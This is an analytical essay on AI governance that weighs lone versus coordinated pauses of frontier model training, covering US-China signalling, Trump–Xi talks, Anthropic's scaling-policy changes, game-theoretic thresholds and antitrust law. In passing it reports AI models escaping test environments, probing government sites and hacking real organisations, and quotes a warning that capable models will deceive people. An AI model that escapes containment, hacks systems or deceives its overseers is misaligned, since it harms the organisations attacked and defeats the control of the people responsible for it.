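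These critics mostly attack the American companies' motives and say less about whether a mutual pause would be desirable if China trusted the offer. None of them runs a commercial developer such as DeepSeek or Moonshot. Still, a Chinese company would need a strong reason to contradict Gao and the foreign ministry, who are closer to power than the scientists who signed the 2023 letter.

### Reasons for China to be careful anyway

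The Chinese government has spent decades trying to control information, so it has an obvious reason to fear AI that nobody controls. Several prominent Chinese scientists have openly warned about the dangers of AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, an American institute that supports an international halt, quotes Zeng's warning to the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. It also quotes Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, who said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Both men are associated with the country's new AI safety body. President Xi Jinping said in September 2026 that AI must develop under human control.

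Such statements are poor signals by Kydd's standard, because they are easy to make and commit China to nothing. The official phrase "secure and controllable" is also ambiguous. It could refer to preventing AI from escaping its developers' control, but it could equally refer to preventing chatbots from criticising the Party. A government worried only about the second would have no reason to slow down training.

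A Chinese developer may already have had the kind of accident that led American labs to stop. Captain Compliance reports that, according to security researchers, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a closed testing environment while working on a task. Moonshot is not publicly known to have paused training afterwards. Meta didn't pause after its own incident, so this doesn't prove that Chinese developers have a different attitude to risk.

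Supporters of a slowdown also argue that American haste makes China hurry too. If Chinese leaders fear what the United States would do with a decisive lead, each American promise to stay ahead makes slowing down look more dangerous to them. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects to Amodei's view that China is a threat because it is autocratic, and argues that people should ask whether it is aggressive. The distinction is fair, but a country that is not aggressive today might become aggressive if it gained a large enough advantage.

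It is hard to tell how much of China's effort this fear explains. The articles in *Global Times* show that Chinese commentators think the United States is trying to hold their country back, but they don't show that any lab trained a model sooner because of this. China would also want AI for its economy even if the United States had none. A calmer American policy might therefore remove one reason for Chinese developers to hurry but leave the others in place.

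### What Chinese developers released

No leading Chinese developer, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, is publicly known to have slowed down or sped up because of the American pauses. Their releases are hard to interpret for the same reasons as Google's. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four days before OpenAI confirmed its pause, so the model can't have been a response to OpenAI's announcement.

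Moonshot is a slightly better case because its next major release came later. It released Kimi K3 in July and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 11 weeks after OpenAI's announcement. That is barely enough time for extra reinforcement learning and testing, and far too little to train a new model from scratch. K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by about a month less than K3 had, so Moonshot evidently did not fall further behind while the Americans paused. But it could have gained that month through better methods, more copying or more chips, without deciding to take advantage of the pause.

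There was also little pause to exploit, since most of the training halted over the summer had resumed before the news came out. Anthropic's later delay was less than a week old in early December.

### The Trump–Xi agreement

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and in September they agreed in Washington that their governments would talk about AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House and the Chinese State Council issued nearly identical texts, except that the American one called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The two governments set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, which was to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. They did not agree to limit training. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, confirmed there were "no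 specific new AI developments".

OpenAI announced its second pause on 25 September, the day the summit ended, and stopped training its newest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) also reported that Trump had agreed to share information on AI dangers with Xi but believed that fears of AI were overblown. Within about a day of OpenAI's announcement, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He explained, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot."

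The incident channel could still be useful. A prompt warning from either government could lead the other country's labs to check their own systems, as OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to do. But Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. Two days before the November meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

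In early September, Bessent said that the Chinese would not pause. In a speech on 10 November, he described a broader dialogue. He expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be modest progress towards verification, because each side would at least know what the other meant by a safe model.

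Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails, but that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports just beforehand. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi asked for cooperation on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement does not limit how fast developers in either country can train models.

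The 1963 US-Soviet hotline also came just before the limited nuclear test ban, but by then both governments wanted the ban. Trump has said publicly that he does not want the equivalent for AI.

### A company's pause under an unwilling government

A pause by Anthropic can show that the company is willing to lose time. But Chinese officials care more about whether American AI as a whole will slow down, and Anthropic can offer little assurance of that.

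Suppose a Chinese official is 90 per cent sure that Anthropic will keep to its delay, but sees only a 50 per cent chance that the other American labs will also hold back and that Washington will let them. Multiplying the two gives a 45 per cent chance of a slower American frontier, well below the two-thirds that the assurance game required. Even if an inspector proved that Anthropic had stopped, the chance would rise only to 50 per cent. Trump's remark about brakes lowers the second probability, which Anthropic can't influence.

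Official opposition can make a company that pauses seem more sincere, because it risks more by stopping. Anthropic has already had a serious dispute with the government over its restrictions on military use. The Fudan scholars recount that in February 2026, after the company refused to drop them, Trump told federal agencies to suspend their use of its technology and the defence secretary designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic said this could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. A Chinese observer could conclude that Anthropic is sincere but that Washington might force it to abandon its position.

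The American government can also interrupt a company's work for reasons unrelated to restraint. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both models from everyone. The order was an export control, so it gave China no reason to hold back a model of its own, though from abroad the withdrawal might have looked like a developer holding back a dangerous model.

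A Chinese developer that wanted to reciprocate would have a similar problem. China's foreign ministry has declined to endorse a pause, and even if the developer slowed down anyway, Americans would still wonder whether the Chinese government had a stronger programme elsewhere.

### What nobody has tested

China's government has publicly declined to join the slowdown that American executives proposed, but has agreed to talk about risks. It is an assumption that China would also refuse a mutual slowdown that both governments supported and could check. Amodei bases his argument on China's incentives, which are strong, but American labs also had strong incentives to keep training in 2026, and two of them paused after accidents. A serious accident in China could change minds there too.

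The opposite assumption, that Chinese leaders fear losing control enough to give up some progress, has no better support. No Chinese official is known to have offered to delay a training run if the Americans did. The Trump administration has not publicly made such an offer to China either, and tighter chip limits just before a summit would have made one harder to believe.

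## Should a leading developer stop alone or only if others do?

In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, argued in *When AI builds itself* that a pause by one lab would achieve fairly little. A lab could stop immediately on its own, but this would mainly "change who the front-runner is", and everyone might be less safe if the least cautious developers used the time to catch up. Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Almost six months later, it postponed its next pretraining run on its own.

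A joint pause of this kind is hard to arrange. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* calls this "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Anthropic pointed out that earlier treaty verification systems took decades to build, and that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

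Anthropic's offer doesn't specify any labs, length or date, so a competitor wanting to accept it would not know what to do first. Competitors can still infer from the offer that Anthropic sees itself in an assurance game, where each player prefers to cooperate if the others do.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards were not ready before its models reached the next level of danger. This commitment applied regardless of what other labs did, until Anthropic removed it in February 2026. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

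The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic later gave the same reason for doubting lone pauses in general. This reasoning is consistent with both its decision in February to withdraw its pledge to stop alone and its statement in June that it would probably stop if others did too.

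In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. The danger levels had proved hard to measure. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also doubted that one company could build the strongest safeguards. It cited a RAND report for the claim that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. If a model had needed such security, the old promise could have required Anthropic to stop until the government helped, perhaps for years.

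In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything. A competitor that saw Anthropic withdraw one promise as it became harder to keep does have reason to discount the next. But Anthropic made the change openly, and before it reached the levels where the promise would have been hardest to keep. The old policy had also influenced rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version, though writing a policy is much easier than pausing.

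Anthropic replaced the pledge with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level contain the risk, it will delay until it contains the risk at least as well as they do.

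Neither commitment covers a careless rival close behind, which is the situation most people mean by a race. In that situation, Anthropic may pause but has not promised to, a freedom it made explicit in April in version 3.1 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's rulebook has a similar gap. Mink notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that OpenAI can adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. One careless lab could therefore lead both leading companies to loosen their rules.

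### How likely a lone pause must be to spread

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks people are too quick to call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith's example is an assurance game between two countries that could each build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it first, 60 per cent if the other does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, you have a strong reason to rush too, because building it first is slightly safer. If the other country is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and winning may well not be worth that.

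Katja Grace, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith cites, questioned the comparison of AI development to an arms race in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. In an ordinary arms race, a country gains by building more weapons whatever its rival does, but it gains nothing by being first to build an AI system that destroys it.

Carlsmith concludes that a country can bring about the race it fears by assuming its rival will defect. But the argument holds only if both sides believe in the danger. A competitor that thinks the risk is imaginary will rush whatever the others do, and will not want a joint slowdown either. This situation is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would at least prefer stopping together to racing.

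Carlsmith's figures also give a rough test of a lone pause. Suppose your side pauses, and the other side either slows down too, with probability q, or takes first place. The chance of extinction is then 10q + 60(1 − q), or 60 − 50q per cent, compared with 50 per cent if you keep racing, so pausing is safer when q is above 20 per cent. If a short pause would lose you first place only half the time when the other side doesn't follow, the risk in that case is 55 per cent, and the threshold falls to about 11 per cent.

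The percentages are invented, but they show how two people who agree about the dangers of AI can disagree about a lone pause. On these figures, someone who thinks the pause has a 5 per cent chance of spreading should oppose it, and someone who puts the chance at 25 per cent should support it.

### A pause as an alarm

Supporters of a lone pause think Anthropic underestimates q because it considers only competitors' direct responses. In their proposal, a leading lab would stop developing stronger models for about three months, move everyone to safety research, let outsiders verify the pause, and ask other labs to join. They expect that politicians and the public would find it hard to dismiss a warning from a company giving up so much money. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would also face pressure, since their leaders have said they would stop if others did.

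Some supporters add that a leader has little to lose by giving up its place, because whoever takes over will make AI safe if that is easy, and every lab will fail if it is extremely hard. This leaves out the cases in between, where a careful lab would succeed and a careless one would not. Carlsmith's gap between 50 and 60 per cent represents those cases. Supporters also expect followers to gain little in three months, but a follower at full pace would gain three months, about the whole lag of the best open-weight model in December 2026.

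The best evidence for the alarm theory is Mythos, the model that Anthropic held back in April. Axios reported that its disclosure pushed the Trump administration into "an unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper". Supporters also point to the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office, who responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. They argue that people took the model's hacking ability seriously because Anthropic was willing to lose sales over it. But Anthropic announced the ability and the restriction together, so nobody can separate their effects.

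The alarm also had results that Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes two months in which the administration restricted some models and selectively released others, with few rules. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials controlled who could use finished models but did not produce the slowdown in training that a pausing lab would hope for.

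Accidents seem to have been enough to alarm politicians without a pause, and a lab can publish an account of an accident without giving up any of its lead. On 4 August 2026, before OpenAI formally announced its slowdown, Congressman Josh Gottheimer called for mandatory rules because models had escaped and hacked real organisations (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). A month later, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws described reports of such behaviour as "a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

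Sceptics therefore say that a pausing lab must show the evidence that led it to stop. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it said that he had not been consistently candid but gave few details, and he was back within days. A lab that stopped training with a vague statement about inadequate safety would cause similar confusion. To persuade its rivals, it would need results they could reproduce, preferably with confirmation from an outside institute that the rivals' models had the same fault. On this view, the pause would show that the lab believed its own evidence, but rivals would be persuaded mainly by the evidence itself.

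Another objection to stopping alone is that a lab can do it only once. If it loses its lead, it can't stop as the leader again, so it should wait until the evidence is strong enough to make others follow. This is a serious argument against an indefinite stop but a weaker one against short stops, since OpenAI paused twice in 2026 and remained among the leaders.

A long pause might also undermine the safety research it was meant to help. A lab that stops improving its models could lose customers and investors, and then the computing power its researchers need. Supporters of a pause reply that Anthropic's earlier stands on principle, such as its refusal to drop restrictions on military use, seem to have helped its business. However, most customers could ignore that dispute with the Pentagon but would soon notice if a competitor had a better model.

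### How restraint can do harm

Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of lone restraint that supporters tend to conflate. A developer can burn a lead, slowing down while it is comfortably ahead and speeding up again before anyone passes it, or it can drop out, stopping even though it will fall behind. Burning a lead is much less risky, but the slowdown can last only as long as the lead allows. Anthropic's commitment that applies when it is ahead is an example of burning a lead, and its six-week delay may be short enough to count as one too. A developer that drops out can still do safety research for everyone, but those that stay in the race will keep creating the danger it wanted to avoid.

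Carlsmith supports restraint in general but lists several ways it could backfire. It might give ground to authoritarian governments. A badly run slowdown could provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. Unused progress could also build up and then reach an unprepared society all at once. One of Carlsmith's greatest worries is the concentration of power, because whoever enforced a joint slowdown would gain control over AI. A lone pause largely avoids that problem because nobody has to enforce it.

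Even a perfectly managed joint pause would delay the benefits of safe superintelligence. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, and puts the yearly risk of a non-AI catastrophe that ends humanity's future at 0.1 per cent. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a pause would easily achieve that, but later years might not.

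### Slowing down until there are rules

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes something between a lone stop and an agreement. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". Eventually he wants auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce standards that a lab must meet before it develops stronger models. Until then, OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He and Altman had already called in June for an international organisation that could slow frontier development, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

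Pachocki does not think everyone should simply stop. The strongest argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against other people's dangerous AI. A lab that accepts this argument can always find a reason to postpone its next slowdown.

One advantage of his proposal is that the labs don't have to stop at the same time. If three labs each stopped for two weeks three times a year, each would lose six weeks and none would gain on the others. But if only one did so, it would lose six weeks to the others every year, and a lab that decides to slow down can't make slowdowns common by itself. The arrangement would also penalise honesty, because a lab that looked hard for problems would find more reasons to stop.

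In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), the AI researcher and entrepreneur Jeremy Howard proposed restraining only the leader. Under his rule, the lab with the top-ranked model would not use it to develop frontier AI, but would give everyone else access. He claimed that the frontier would then stand still by definition. That doesn't follow, because another lab could use the model to build a better one. That lab would then become the leader, and the rule would work only if it accepted the same restriction. Howard did not want a slowdown and was mainly accusing Anthropic of doing the opposite of what its warnings implied.

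### What *Pacing the Frontier* asked for

Employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, so that the world would have the option. They did not ask any company to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause".

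The signatories included Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives a count from the first evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Another 62 people from Meta had signed by that evening, but xAI was notably missing. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

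The statement won that support partly because it required so little. Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants an international halt, welcomed it but thought it played down the danger. He would have liked it to mention an option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". thezvi agreed on the substance but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. The statement is therefore a rather weak signal to competitors. It shows that senior people at rival labs want the means to slow down together, but a lab could endorse it and keep training at full speed.

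### A pledge that waits for the last signature

Labs could commit to a pause without any of them having to stop first. Suppose three labs at about the same level draft a pledge not to start any training run above a certain size for three months, beginning on the day all three have signed. Each lab assigns a value of 10 to a joint pause, 0 to everyone continuing to race, and −6 to pausing while at least one of the others races. It thinks each of the others has an independent 50 per cent chance of joining, so there is a 25 per cent chance that both will.

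If the lab pauses for three months and hopes the others will too, its average score is 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 6, or −2. If it signs the conditional pledge instead, the average is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 0, or 2.5. When one lab refuses, the other two keep training and don't fall behind. They may still have paid lawyers, annoyed investors and shown their rivals that they were willing to slow down. If all that lowers the score by 1, signing still averages 1.5.

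The pledge also changes the choice facing a lab in a prisoner's dilemma. Such a lab would most like to race while the others hold back, but if it refuses to sign, the others keep racing too. It can only choose between everyone pausing and no one pausing, and it prefers that everyone pause.

This could fail in three ways. First, the labs might all wait for one another. If each lab thinks each of the others is only 30 per cent likely to sign, it sees a 9 per cent chance that both will, so signing is worth 0.09 × 10 − 1, or −0.1, and all three hold off. If one signs anyway, the second needs only the third to join, so signing is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1, or 2. Once two have signed, signing is worth 9 to the third. A first signature could therefore lead the other two to sign, and the first signer would risk 1, compared with 6 for pausing alone.

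A lab might also delay signing to get better terms. The last to sign has a veto, so it could demand a higher size limit or a start date after its own next training run. A leader would prefer a limit that keeps everyone where they are, and a follower one that lets it catch up first.

Cheating becomes attractive once the pledge is in force. Suppose a secret training run raises a lab's score from 10 to 13 if nobody notices, but discovery ends the pledge and leaves the lab with 0. Inspectors need at least a 23 per cent chance of catching the run to make cheating worse than complying on average. If the run could win a decisive lead and a score of 50, they need at least an 80 per cent chance. The pledge would therefore need far better inspection as AI came closer to building its own successors.

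A fourth lab that hadn't signed, three months behind and working at the leaders' usual pace, would draw level with them by the end of a three-month pause. The three leaders could require its signature as well, but if each lab has a 50 per cent chance of signing, the chance that all the others sign would fall from 25 to 12.5 per cent. They could instead agree that the pledge lapses once an outsider comes within a month of them. That would shorten the pause to two months and let the outsider end it by catching up.

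### What competition law allows

Geoff Penington, one of OpenAI's signatories, wrote beside his name that coordinating a slowdown "comes with a host of eg antitrust issues". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why US antitrust (competition) law treats a lone pause and a joint one differently. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A lab that decides by itself to stop has made no agreement, so it runs little legal risk. If competitors agree to stop, a court could regard them as a cartel restricting its output.

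American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they ordinarily treat an agreement to limit output as illegal in itself, whatever the reasons for it. Even under the rule of reason, courts might not accept safety as a defence. When a society of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company could not count on it.

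The legal risk of a joint pause depends on how the labs design it. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead sees little legal difficulty if each lab pauses voluntarily under public pressure, but a great deal if the labs sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts between each lab and the same auditor would be easier to defend, though one lab's failed test would still halt its rivals' work.

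The three-lab pledge would be at the dangerous end of this range. The signatures, notices, inspections and penalties that would make it reliable would also help prove that the labs had an agreement. Three separate public promises, each conditional on the other two, might look better but would work in much the same way. The labs could face years of litigation and damages equal to three times the harm. A promise from federal officials not to prosecute would not fully protect them, because state attorneys general could still sue.

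Competition law therefore pushes labs towards the lone pauses that Anthropic considers least useful. It also favours Pachocki's voluntary slowdowns, provided that each lab decides independently. Felstead does not want a general exemption for AI companies because some might use it as cover for ordinary collusion. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance on when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. Congress could solve the problem more cleanly by requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Such a law would also deal with labs that wait or refuse to sign, at least within the United States, but Felstead thinks it is the least likely solution in the near term.
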